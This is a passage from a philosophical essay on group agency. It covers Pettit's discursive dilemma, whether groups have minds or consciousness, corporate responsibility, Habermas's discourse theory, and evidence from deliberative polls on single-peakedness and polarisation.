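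The first four steps describe a pressure on groups rather than a law. A small club whose members think alike may never face a dilemma, and political parties sometimes promise incompatible things and win elections. Pettit allows for occasional inconsistency and claims only that a group could not routinely contradict itself and remain effective or credible. That seems right for a company that has to pay its bills, but perhaps less so for a debating society whose resolutions nobody has to carry out.

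The fifth step expresses a common view about individuals. If Sue believes that the shop closes at five and learns that it is six, we expect her to conclude that the shop is closed or to give up one of those two beliefs. If she never made such adjustments, it would be hard to say what she believed. Pettit uses this requirement against Quinton, because the attitudes that "all or most" members hold need not fit together.

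He also uses it to show that a theory of shared intention is not enough for a theory of group agents. Even when all the members know they have agreed to treat each majority vote as the group's decision, the group can contradict itself from one month to the next. This does not refute Bratman, who set out to explain how people act together, but it shows that the members of the philosophy department need a policy for cases in which majority votes conflict, as well as their policy of abiding by those votes.

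For the sixth step, Pettit considers several reasons someone might have for denying that the group really has attitudes. One is that attitudes require some special mental material, but he replies that there is nothing inherently mental about the biological material of our brains. Another is that a device might behave rationally only because somebody outside it had arranged all its responses in advance. That isn't true of a group that works out its own judgments. It might also seem unclear what a group's attitudes are about, but they take their content from the words in which the members express them. (Other philosophers have raised further objections to group minds.)

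The pay sacrifice example supports the last step. Suppose the workers have agreed to decide by voting on the premises. Once the chairman has counted the votes, he can announce that "our intention is fixed" and that they will give up the pay rise. At that moment, no worker intends this. Each may come to intend it afterwards, but only because the group has already decided, so the group's intention cannot consist of theirs.

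The workers' decision is a better case for a separate group intention than Gilbert's example of Ned and Olive on the hill, whose shared intention was supposed to survive although neither was going to act on it. The decision can explain what happens next, because the workers accept the procedure and will act on its result. If they refused to accept the result, the chairman's announcement would be only words, and it would be hard to maintain that the group intended anything.

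Not every member has to vote to take part in a group agent. Pettit thinks that some may endorse its decisions by not using their power to object or leave. The later paper goes further and says that members must play their parts knowingly but need not do so willingly. Someone who takes a job because he would otherwise starve can help constitute a company. The argument can therefore apply to firms and states, but it does not guarantee that a group wills what its members would freely have chosen.

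A group agent can also commit itself in ways that a collection of people cannot. If an opinion poll finds that the public wants lower taxes and more spending on defence and everything else, nobody can accuse the public of breaking its word. Each person polled may have a consistent policy, and the public has no procedure for reconciling them. A party with the same combination of policies is open to criticism because it can reconcile them. For this reason, Pettit calls such groups institutional persons as well as agents, although "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". They have no senses or memories of their own, and they form judgments only on matters relevant to their purposes.

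A group's words can be more binding in one respect than an individual's. If I say I intend to help you and then don't, I can plead that I misread my own mind. A group cannot use this excuse when its authorised spokesperson announces an intention, because her announcement, made under the members' procedure, gives the group that intention. *Five elements of group agency* argues that the group can also rule out a change of mind when it has enough to gain from others' confidence. A company that depends on its creditors, for example, has a strong reason to keep its word.

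### How group judgments depend on members

Pettit holds that a group's attitudes supervene on facts about its members, even though the workers' group can decide on a sacrifice that they all reject. One set of facts supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. For example, the picture on a screen supervenes on the colours of its pixels, because it cannot change while every pixel stays the same. So, on his view, two groups whose members had the same judgments and were disposed to accept the same procedures would have the same group judgments.

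A group's judgments could supervene on its members' judgments in two ways. In the first, the group's view on each proposition depends only on what the members think about that proposition. List calls this propositionwise supervenience and says that aggregate attitudes have it once the aggregation rule is fixed. Under majority rule, for example, the votes on the pay sacrifice alone determine the aggregate view of it.

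The alternative is that the group's view on a proposition depends on the members' whole sets of judgments. *Group agency and supervenience* calls this "setwise" supervenience and argues that a rational group will generally need it. In the original company case, all three workers reject the sacrifice, but each premise wins a majority, so the group gives up the rise. Now suppose all three think the danger is slight, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. They still all reject the sacrifice, but the group keeps the rise. Since the votes on the sacrifice are the same in both cases, they cannot determine the group's decision, which depends instead on the votes on the premises, together with the procedure.

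The party's judgments also depend on its history. Two parties whose members have identical views today may be committed to different policies because they voted on the issues in different orders. The party's judgments must therefore supervene partly on the members' past votes and their readiness to treat those votes as binding. These are still facts about individuals, so the argument does not require a group mind that exists independently of the members.

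Philosophers disagree about how much independence this leaves the group. In their book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit claim that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) replies that this conclusion does not follow from the way group judgments depend on members' attitudes to other propositions. The reply has some force in the simplest cases. Anyone who knows the workers' nine answers to the three questions, and knows that the votes on the premises determine the group's decision, can easily calculate that decision. The result of a straw-vote procedure is harder to predict, since the members still have to choose which vote to give up. In both cases, however, knowing only whether each worker wants to give up her pay rise is not enough to predict the group's decision.

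## Whether a group agent has a mind

A sceptic can accept Pettit's account of how the three workers reach their decision and still deny that their group has a mind. Three people voted, and the chairman worked out what followed from the votes. On this view, saying that the group intends to give up the pay rise is just shorthand for what those people did.

### Figures of speech

Fictionalism is the view that group agents are fictions. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who wrote about groups as agents only "for the sake of brevity of discussion". Quinton held much the same view. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three versions and rejects them all. An expressive fiction is a metaphor, as when people say that the bond market is nervous. On the pragmatic version, which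 Pettit finds in Hobbes, the agency really belongs to whoever speaks for the group, such as a ruler or the majority of an assembly. A theoretical fiction is a modelling device, such as when a scholar of international relations gives each country "beliefs" about its rival's defence budget without supposing that countries believe anything.

Pettit answers Hobbes with the discursive dilemma, since a majority that contradicts itself cannot speak for the group. To answer the theoretical version, he relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system is an agent if we can successfully interpret it as one.

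Moen accepts that majorities can contradict themselves but denies that the group therefore controls its own judgments. He argues from a principle that List and Pettit also accept, that we should ascribe no more mentality to a thing than we need to explain its behaviour. He thinks the members' beliefs and preferences are enough to explain the group's behaviour.

In the contract case, Judge 1 accepts only that there was a contract and Judge 2 accepts only that there was a breach, so the defendant is liable if all three judges vote sincerely on the two issues. But if Judges 1 and 2 care most about the verdict, Judge 1 can deny that there was a contract and Judge 2 can deny that there was a breach. The defendant then wins, as he would in a direct vote on liability. If each instead cares most that the court endorse the one issue he accepts, both can vote for liability even in a direct vote, and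 the defendant loses under either method. What the judges want determines the result, whichever method they use. Whoever decides which questions the court will vote on also influences the result.

This explanation assumes that the judges can guess one another's votes and are willing to misreport their views. Moen replies that even an honest vote reflects the voter's preferences, such as a preference for following the procedure. That is true, but Pettit never denied that groups decide through the choices of individuals. The question is whether describing only those choices leaves anything out. *Five elements of group agency* points out that a corporation is organised to update its attitudes even when its personnel change. A supplier who knows that a firm wants to cut costs can predict that the firm will look for a cheaper contract, without knowing who works in its purchasing department. If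 we explained the firm's behaviour in terms of particular employees, we would need a new explanation whenever one of them left.

### Members who keep the group consistent

A different objection applies even if everybody votes honestly. In *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, Roth (2014) imagines three colleagues who arrive in Chicago for a conference and agree to take the train from the airport only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Their views follow the same pattern as the workers' views on the pay rise, so voting on the three points puts them all on a train that none of them would have chosen, and the one who wanted a view of the lake won't get it.

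Roth asks why she boards. If she is simply irrational, it is hard to see how she could recognise, as a member deciding what to do, that the group must be consistent. If she has a good reason, it is presumably that she intends the three of them to abide by their joint decisions. In that case she is acting on her own intention, as are the others, and their intentions explain why all three are on the train. The gap between the group's intention and its members' intentions, which was supposed to show that the group has a separate mind, appears only if we ignore these intentions.

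Pettit could avoid this problem by treating the group mind as a hypothesis of social science, since a social scientist need not assume that the members are rational. But Roth doubts that any social theory is well enough established to persuade people who find group minds incredible, especially when rival theories explain the same events through individuals.

His objection shows that the group's intention depends on what its members intend, but it is less clear that their intentions make the group's intention superfluous. The members may all intend to abide by the vote, whatever the result, but only the group's decision settles whether they are to take the train or a taxi. The group's intention to take the train may therefore be real, even though it consists only of the members' votes and their readiness to act on the result.

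That readiness raises a further problem. Suppose some graduate students decide to tell the head of their department about a bad policy, and it falls to Andre to tell her. Pettit says that it is always up to the individual whether to act in the group's name. But if telling her is still up to Andre, the students have not settled whether they will tell her, so they don't yet intend to.

One might answer that somebody else will go if Andre doesn't, but nobody else may be available. Even if someone is, somebody has to send that person on the group's behalf, which raises the same question again. The students might instead predict that Andre will go, as Maya predicts that Tom will paint. But if Andre then forgets, this would mean only that the group made a false prediction, whereas intuitively it has failed to carry out its intention.

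Roth suggests that Andre must treat the matter as settled and act on the group's decision as directly as people normally act on their own earlier plans. The group would then need some authority over him, and Roth does not try to show where that authority comes from. He adds that he is not yet convinced that groups have minds. Gilbert's joint commitment might supply the authority if Andre took part in the decision, but such a commitment would be harder to find for an employee who joined last week.

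### Whether a group can make up its mind

In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) asks how a group agent could come into existence. According to Pettit, people form a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. But undertaking something looks like the act of an agent, so the group would have to exist before it could create itself. Pettit and David Schweikard had described the founding of a group as a joint action, in which each person intends that they set it up together. If Bratman is right that people can act jointly without forming a group agent, their account removes the puzzle. But it does so by giving the founders' individual intentions a larger role, which Roth thinks makes a separate group mind harder to defend.

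Pettit also claims that some groups are persons, because they can make up their minds and speak for themselves. In *Groups with minds of their own making*, Townsend objects to his account of both abilities. For Pettit, people make up their minds by regulating their attitudes. They check whether their beliefs are consistent, look for evidence, and arrange their lives so that they do not lose a belief they have good reason to hold. Townsend thinks this describes someone whose ability to make up her mind has failed. A gambler may know that a run of red does not make black more likely, find herself believing otherwise at the roulette table, and ask her friends to keep her away from it. Normally, a person who concludes that black is no more likely thereby believes it and has nothing further to do. The members of an organised group are always in something like the gambler's position, because they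 can influence the group's judgment only from the outside, through votes and procedures.

He makes a similar point about speech. If Per tells you that Oslo is south of Bergen, you can ask him why he thinks so, and he owes you reasons. Pettit concentrates instead on the responsibility to keep the beliefs one has professed. That suits a company's spokesperson, whose main task may be to tell investors where the company stands, but it leaves out much of what makes people answerable for what they say.

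The first criticism describes how a vote looks to a single voter, and it may look different for the group as a whole. Once the workers have completed their procedure, the group doesn't need to do anything more to make the result its judgment. The second criticism fits some groups better than others, since courts publish reasons for their rulings and have to defend them. Even if Townsend is right, a group could be an agent, because he is criticising an account of persons, and a dog may have beliefs and aims without being able to make up its mind in the way he describes.

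### Unity and interpretation

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), Carol Rovane argues that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to reason from a single point of view, which involves resolving contradictions, ranking aims and acting on the conclusion. Several people can achieve such a point of view together for the sake of a project, and one human being might contain more than one. If two scientists pooled all their evidence and asked only what they should conclude together, Rovane could regard them as one agent for the purposes of their research.

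Rovane does not count it against groups that they have to work to be consistent, because individuals do too. She also accepts that a group may achieve unity at the expense of its members' own unity. Pettit resists this, insisting that natural persons always have priority. Rovane's standard is demanding. Few large companies reason from a single point of view about everything they do, so the standard fits small, close collaborations best.

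Deborah Tollefsen develops an idea of Daniel Dennett's and argues that a group is an agent if we can successfully explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and aims to it. We do this with companies and governments all the time, even though we usually know little about the people inside them.

Moen describes a case in which such an interpretation fails. Suppose the three workers all know that the danger of electrocution is serious, but two of them want to keep their pay rise, so they vote that it isn't. The group then rejects something that every member knows to be true. An outsider cannot explain this by the group's evidence and aims, only by what the two workers wanted. However, explaining a person's hallucination also requires looking below the level of her beliefs and aims, and we do not conclude that she was never an agent. A group whose members routinely deceived it would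 be a much weaker candidate for agency.

Interpretation may also lead us to count too many things as agents. Roth notes that a puppet may behave intelligently, but we need only the puppeteer's mind to explain its behavior. The same may be true of a group that a charismatic leader controls completely. List more cautiously holds that successful interpretation is good evidence of agency but does not constitute it.

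### A causal test

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns the idea of successful interpretation into a mathematical test. The motivating concern is that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form an agent with goals that none of them has, but the test applies to groups of any kind. It compares a detailed causal model, which contains all the members and what each of them responds to, with a simple one, which contains one decision-maker with one set of preferences. A translation rule matches each change in the detailed model to a change in the simple one. The group counts as a collective agent if both models give the same results under all such changes and the decision-maker in the simple model always chooses rationally, given its preferences.

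The test considers changes because a model may fit everything a group has done so far but fail as soon as someone's preferences change. It must also exclude trivial cases. Anything, even a stone, maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour varies with its circumstances.

In their main example, the citizens of several countries vote on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen's utility has the form

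*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the world total. The first two terms represent what the citizen gains from pollution at home, with smaller and smaller gains from each extra unit, and the last represents the harm that pollution everywhere does to him. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. A tax or a campaign can lower a citizen's *a*, which makes him want less pollution.

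The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form and its own numbers *A*, *B* and *D*. Given what the other countries do, such an agent does best by choosing

*q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

so it pollutes less if the world total harms it more. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, changed the citizens' preferences, and trained a neural network to translate those changes into changes in the countries' preferences. They then compared the model's predictions with a baseline that always predicts the original level of pollution. The errors below are averages, added up over the five countries.

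| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method chooses the level with the greatest total benefit to the citizens and charges each citizen for any loss that his vote causes the others, so that nobody gains by lying. Treating the countries as agents works well here because the sum of many utilities of the form above has the same form, so a country that maximises the total behaves just like one large citizen. Under the median method, the country adopts the middle proposal, and the model is nearly as accurate. Under the last method, a citizen chosen by lot decides for everyone, and the model is worse than the baseline, partly because nobody can predict the draw. Each chosen citizen may be perfectly rational, but the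 country has no stable aims from one draw to the next.

Jørgensen and colleagues also give an example in which no part has the aim of the whole. In a common design for machine-learning systems, an "actor" selects actions that a "critic" scores highly, while training adjusts the critic's scores to match the reward the actions actually bring. Neither part maximises the reward, but the researchers prove that a valid simple model treats the pair as one agent that does.

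The test is useful for deciding when we can safely ignore what happens inside a group. But it seems too easy to pass as a test of which groups have a will, because it depends only on behaviour. Even a prediction market might pass, although its traders have made no decisions together.

### Consciousness

Having beliefs and intentions is different from having experiences. In the 1970s the philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China using radios to do the work of the neurons in a brain. He found it hard to believe that the whole system would feel anything, and he used the example against functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends only on how a system is organised.

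Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) that materialists should accept group consciousness. Materialists think that consciousness depends entirely on how physical matter is arranged. Schwitzgebel asks them to imagine two kinds of intelligent aliens. One kind has a brain spread over detachable limbs that communicate by light signals. The other looks like a woolly mammoth but has ants in place of neurons. If these creatures talked and planned as we do, he argues, it would be prejudice to deny that they were conscious because their parts were separated in space or were themselves animals. The United States also has parts that exchange vast amounts of information, and it monitors itself and its surroundings, defends itself and pursues goals. Schwitzgebel concludes that a materialist who accepts that the aliens are conscious has no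 good reason to exclude the United States. Anyone who finds this absurd can take it as a reason to doubt materialism.

A materialist might reply that a conscious being cannot have other conscious beings as parts. This rule would exclude the United States, but it looks arbitrary. If a tiny conscious creature replaced one of your neurons and did exactly the same job, your experience would presumably continue. A better reply is that the aliens are stipulated to behave like conscious individuals, while the United States does so only in some respects. *Five elements of group agency* contrasts human groups with colonies of ants and bees, whose members play their parts more or less mechanically. Citizens can refuse to play theirs. It is unclear whether that difference matters for consciousness, but it gives a materialist some reason to treat the ant-filled mammoth and the United States differently.

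List defends the view that groups can be agents, but in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018) he tentatively argues that they are not conscious. He uses integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts work together as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. The members of a company, who communicate through meetings and messages, are much more loosely connected than the neurons in any one member's brain. According to the theory, when one system contains another, only the more integrated of the two can be conscious, so the members' consciousness rules out the company's.

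List's argument depends on integrated information theory, which many researchers reject, and nobody has measured how integrated a company is. Still, its conclusion is easier to believe than Schwitzgebel's, and it is compatible with groups having intentions. The workers can decide as a group whether to give up their pay rise even if the group feels nothing.

### What people say about corporations

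In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about a corporation sounded. Participants found it natural to say that a corporation believed, wanted or intended something, but odd to say that it was feeling pain or experiencing joy. The researchers concluded that ordinary people readily ascribe mental states to groups as long as those states do not involve experience.

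Later studies have weakened this conclusion. Adam Arico pointed out that the sentences about thoughts often supplied some context, such as what the corporation was thinking about, while the sentences about feelings did not. When he added context, the sentences about feelings sounded more natural. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that people in Hong Kong were more willing than Americans to say that groups have experiences, so the reluctance to say so may be partly cultural. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery questioned whether ordinary people share the philosophers' idea of experience at all. Their participants would say that a simple robot saw red but not that it felt pain, although philosophers count both as experiences.

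Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols raised a more basic difficulty in 2013, with evidence that people often take sentences about a group's mental states to be about its members. Someone who accepts "the company believes that profits will rise" may mean only that the people in the company believe it, as Quinton would have expected. The original ratings therefore show how people talk, but they are poor evidence that people believe in group minds.

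### Whether a group's aims count

Something has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake, as a child's do. A bicycle has no moral standing, although damaging it may wrong its owner. On a common view, standing requires the capacity for experience, because nothing can go well or badly for something that feels nothing. If List is right about consciousness, a company's aims then matter only through their effects on people and other sentient beings. List draws a similar conclusion, and he and Pettit had already argued in *Group Agency* that the rights a group should have depend on the interests of individuals. A company's right to own property is then a useful arrangement that a legislature may restrict if it harms people, whereas a person's right not to be enslaved doesn't depend on its usefulness.

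Andric (2014) reports in *Can groups be autonomous rational agents?* that List and Pettit think group agents can be fit to be held morally responsible. They require that the group faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge what is at stake, and has control over what it does. None of these conditions obviously requires feelings. A company may have responsibilities but no moral standing, which is the opposite of a baby's situation.

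Pettit illustrates why this matters with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the courts convicted nobody. If only individuals can be responsible, no one may be answerable for a large disaster caused by many small failures. Holding the company responsible gives it a reason to change its procedures. But the company cannot suffer, and a fine may hurt employees or shareholders who did nothing wrong. The company's guilt also should not excuse a manager who knew of the danger and ignored it.

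Aims without feelings do not seem to be enough for moral standing, as the pay sacrifice suggests. If a manager ignored the workers' decision and paid them the rise, each would get the outcome he had personally judged to be better. All three would still have a complaint, because the manager had overridden the way they agreed to decide. That complaint doesn't require a fourth party with interests of its own. If the workers later decided unanimously to dissolve their company and all found better jobs, the company's aims would go unfulfilled, but it is hard to see who would have been wronged.

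## A will formed through discussion

The workers' procedure for deciding on the pay sacrifice, like any voting rule, starts from opinions that the members already hold. Deliberative democrats are more interested in how people form those opinions. They argue that a group's members form a common will by exchanging reasons, and that nobody could have found it by counting their opinions beforehand.

The French political theorist Bernard Manin argued for this view in "On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation" (1987). People rarely come to a political question with a full ranking of the options. They know some of the facts and want several things that conflict, often without noticing until someone points it out. Manin criticised Rousseau, among others, for supposing that citizens arrive at the assembly with their wills already formed. If their wills are not yet formed, adding them up cannot make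 a law legitimate. For Manin, a legitimate law results from the deliberation of all, meaning that everyone could take part while opinions were still forming, even if they did not end up unanimous.

Other people have usually shaped our opinions already, so counting those opinions as they are doesn't keep them free of outside influence. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017) point out that the competing sides in an election want to win and mostly inform voters only when it is to their advantage.

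### Habermas's discourse principle

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed the most elaborate theory of this kind. He started from Kant's test for moral rules, under which a rule passes only if one could will that everybody follow it. Kant thought that each person could carry out the test alone. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, objected that this works only if people live in much the same way and want much the same things. Suppose Anna wonders whether equal shares in the cost of the bridge would be fair to Clara. Anna may imagine herself in Clara's place and find that she would gladly pay 30, without knowing that Clara has no reason to cross the river.

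Habermas therefore replaced Kant's test with the *discourse principle*. Under this principle, a norm, or rule about how people should act, is valid only if everyone it concerns could accept it in a discussion where they try to convince one another. A further principle requires that they could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if everybody followed the norm.

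This kind of acceptance differs from a bargain. If Clara agrees to pay 40 because Anna and Bruno will otherwise build the bridge where she can't use it, she has made the best deal she could get. If she agrees because they have convinced her that she will use the bridge most, she has accepted a reason that all three can regard as good. Habermas counts only the second as a discursive agreement.

Habermas took his rules for a fair discussion from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Anyone capable of speaking and acting may take part. Everyone may question any claim, introduce new ones, and express their attitudes, wishes and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Under these conditions, only the "unforced force of the better argument" moves people to say yes or no. No real meeting fully satisfies these rules, but he thought that anyone who argues seriously presupposes them. For example,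 if I say I convinced you by making sure you never heard the other side, I am misusing the word "convinced".

In Grofman and Feld's epistemic reading of Rousseau, a vote measures a common good that exists independently of the vote. Habermas accepted something like this for questions of fact. If everyone agrees after discussion that the river is ten metres deep, their agreement is only evidence of its depth. But if everyone agrees that those who use the bridge should pay for it, their agreement helps to make the rule valid. They can still be mistaken, since a later argument may change their minds. Habermas concluded that people partly discover valid norms and partly construct them. This explains better than the epistemic reading why the result might be their will.

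### Sovereignty without a sovereign

Rousseau gave sovereignty to the people, assembled as one body. Habermas did not think a large modern society could be such a body. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he kept popular sovereignty but moved it from a collective subject to the procedures through which citizens communicate. His new version of the principle is that "all political power derives from the communicative power of citizens" (quoted by the philosopher Jeffrey Flynn). Communicative power is the force that convictions gain when people reach them together in free public discussion.

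A will forms through discussion at two levels. In newspapers, associations and everyday conversation, people raise problems and try out arguments, but they cannot enact laws. A parliament can, after its own debates, which ought to remain open to arguments from outside. *Constitutional state and democracy* quotes Habermas's distinction between a moral principle, which belongs to the way people argue, and a democratic principle, which belongs to the institutions where they argue. The law has to guarantee citizens an effective part in these discussions. Habermas (2006) adds that the process must be public, give everyone an equal opportunity to participate, and justify the presumption that its results are reasonable, mainly because arguments can change what people prefer.

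In *Human Rights and Popular Sovereignty* (1994), Habermas connects basic rights with popular sovereignty through these same procedures. Basic rights protect individuals from the majority, but they also allow citizens to form a common will, which they could not do without the freedom to speak and meet.

Habermas's account has a clear advantage over Bosanquet's, because it doesn't let a ruler claim to know what the people really wills. There is nothing to know apart from what citizens have argued and decided. But a will has to be able to settle what is done, and public discussion never settles anything, so parliament has to. Habermas explains when citizens can regard parliament's decision as their own, but not how millions of them could make a decision together.

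### Deliberating without deciding

Joshua Cohen's ideal is closer to a group that makes decisions. In "Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy" (1989), he describes people who give reasons for their proposals and have equal standing, whatever their wealth or power. They aim for a consensus that each finds persuasive, and nothing binds them in advance except the conditions of the deliberation. An outcome is legitimate if and only if equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on it. The participants also treat having reached a decision this way as a sufficient reason to comply with it. That resembles Gilbert's joint commitment, except that her parties would be bound even by a decision they had made without giving reasons.

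Habermas's view is further from the theories of shared intention. He distinguished communicative action, in which people coordinate by reaching an understanding, from strategic action, in which each tries to influence the others for his own ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, many critics reject his assumption that people who aim at success must be selfish or incapable of stable cooperation. The example of Maya and Tom supports the critics. Each wants the house painted, but also intends that they paint it partly through the other's intention, so neither treats the other as a mere tool.

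Bratman and Habermas both describe people who respond openly to one another, but they disagree about how much reasons matter. On Bratman's account, Maya and Tom share an intention even though they have different reasons for painting. Habermas would require them to convince each other before they had an agreement in the full sense.

People can also deliberate well without committing themselves to anything. Democracy Journal reports on a *deliberative poll* about proposals for reforming democracy. In a deliberative poll, ordinary citizens discuss policy and question experts. No government had asked the participants for a decision, so at the end they filled in surveys about their opinions instead of voting. They presumably shared an intention to discuss the proposals, but they went home without any intention to act on them together.

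Habermas saw a similar gap even when people fully agree. Someone can be convinced that a rule is right and still break it, so consensus does not lead directly to action, and he looked to the law to supply the missing motive. Bratman and Gilbert address this further step, from agreeing on what would be good to being committed to doing it.

### Agreeing about the disagreement

Discussion might still make the vote that follows more meaningful. Riker argued that cycles undermine the idea of a popular will, but cycles cannot occur if preferences are single-peaked. In *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, Miller (1992) suggested that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked. In *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, Dryzek and List (2003) used this idea to reconcile the study of voting paradoxes with deliberative democracy, although many theorists had thought the two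 were at odds.

Their argument does not depend on people coming to want the same thing. List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, distinguishes substantive agreement, where people have the same preferences, from agreement at a meta-level, where they agree on the dimension along which they differ. Suppose three voters rank three sources of electricity:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
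| Voter 1 | coal | gas | wind |
| Voter 2 | gas | wind | coal |
| Voter 3 | wind | coal | gas |

Majorities prefer coal to gas, gas to wind, and wind to coal. The three voters then discuss the options and come to see the decision as a choice between cheap power and clean power. They learn that coal is the cheapest and dirtiest source, wind is the most expensive and cleanest, and gas is in between. Voter 3, who cares most about clean power, realises that she should prefer gas to coal. The voters still have different first choices, but the cycle is gone because gas now beats both coal and wind by two votes to one.

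In the discussion, the voters had to settle on one dimension, agree where each option lies on it, and rank the options by their distance from their own favourite. List thinks the second step is often a matter of fact and the third a matter of rationality. The first is harder because people have to agree on what matters. Perhaps Voter 3 put gas last because it would come from a hostile country. The line from cheap to clean leaves out that reason. If she moves gas up to fit the line, the group removes the cycle by ignoring one of her concerns.

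Aldred (2004), in a comment on Dryzek and List's article, accepts that much of the supposed tension between the two traditions is illusory. But he and others doubt that many issues fit a single dimension. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, answers that less agreement may be enough. Amartya Sen showed that majority preferences remain consistent if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Cycles also become unlikely once most voters' preferences fit a common dimension.

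List has also proved a theorem about discussion itself. Suppose that people's rankings after a discussion depend only on everyone's rankings before it. The discussion must be able to start from any rankings, produce proper rankings, and preserve unanimity, and each person's old ranking must sometimes affect her new one. Finally, how people compare two options afterwards must depend only on how they all compared those two before. With three or more options, a discussion can meet all these conditions only if nobody ever changes her mind. The last condition is the natural one to give up, because Voter 3 reconsidered coal and gas by thinking about all three options together. The drawback of giving it up is that people may be able to influence the discussion by misrepresenting what they think of a third option.

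### What happened in deliberative polls

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested the argument with data from nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues. In each poll, the organisers interviewed a random sample of citizens and sent them balanced briefing materials. These citizens then spent a weekend discussing the issues in randomly assigned small groups with neutral moderators, and questioned experts and policy makers who disagreed with one another. At the end, the participants answered the original questions again.

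The researchers measured closeness to single-peakedness as the share of participants who fit the line that fits the most people. For the three electricity voters, this share is two thirds before the discussion and 1 afterwards. With three options and no ties, it is never less than two thirds, because at most a third of the participants fail to fit when the option that the fewest people rank last is in the middle of the line.

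On average, the share rose by 0.101, but the change depended on how much public attention the issue had already received:

| Earlier attention | Number of issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The largest increase, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue. The options had a natural order, from no sharing to compulsory sharing. The share fell from 0.828 to 0.776 on whether Australia should become a republic.

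People did not generally come to want the same things. Agreement on first choices increased on only four of the thirteen issues. In one Texas poll on electricity, 112 participants initially put the same option first, and none of the other three options had more than 18 supporters. Afterwards, the initial favourite had 79 supporters and another option had 69. Yet more participants than before had rankings of the options that fitted a common line.

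Where the researchers could measure knowledge, the participants' average share of correct answers to factual questions rose by about 22 percentage points. Closeness to single-peakedness rose by 0.147 among those who finished better informed and by only 0.052 among the rest, so the participants were probably not just copying politicians' rankings. An experiment within the New Haven poll also suggests that the discussion was responsible. Half of the participants discussed tax revenue first and the other half discussed the local airport first. In each half, most or all of the increase on tax revenue came while that half was discussing it.

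These findings are a weaker answer to Riker than they may seem. On all thirteen issues, some option could beat or tie with each of the others before the discussion, so discussion had no cycle at the top to remove. Riker had also predicted that discussion would produce single-peaked preferences only on minor issues. List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without attracting attention, which is true of electricity supply. They suggest that the well-known issues showed no increase because people had already thought about them. But those issues had only three options each, so their average of 0.751 was not far above the minimum of two thirds.

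The polls provide better support for Manin. On eight of the thirteen issues, a different option won head-to-head comparisons after the weekend than before it. An official who treated Friday's opinions as the people's will would often have chosen something that the same people, better informed, no longer preferred on Sunday.

### When discussion divides people

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed to evidence that discussion tends to move members of a group further in the direction they already lean, which he called the law of group polarisation. In 2005, he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had about sixty people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, both in Colorado, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups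 more conservative, even when members gave their opinions anonymously.

Sunstein offers two explanations. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments people hear favor that side, and people also adjust their opinions so that others will think well of them. The first explanation is awkward for deliberative democrats, since people may be responding sensibly to the arguments they hear. Everyone in a Boulder group could have spoken freely and questioned every claim, but the groups did not meet Habermas's other condition, that everyone concerned take part.

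Deliberative polls come closer to meeting this condition, because random assignment puts people with different views in the same group. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for polarisation, homogenisation (opinions within a group becoming more alike) and domination (opinions moving towards those of the socially advantaged) in such polls, and found no strong or regular tendency towards any of these. In *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive*, Fishkin (2025) argues that deliberation can even reduce polarisation. He invented the deliberative poll and is hardly neutral, but his claim is compatible with the results from Colorado, where the members of each group held similar views from the start.

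Preferences can also be both polarised and single-peaked. If half the voters want a small budget, half want a large one, and everyone puts the medium budget second, majority preferences do not cycle, but the voters are as far apart as they can be. Discussion could therefore make a vote more coherent while leaving people less willing to accept the result.

Most political discussion has no organiser who mixes the groups. Late in his life, Habermas worried that people who rely on social media were beginning to communicate in fragmented, closed circles. If so, their discussions would resemble those in Colorado more than those in the polls.

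### Whose reasons count

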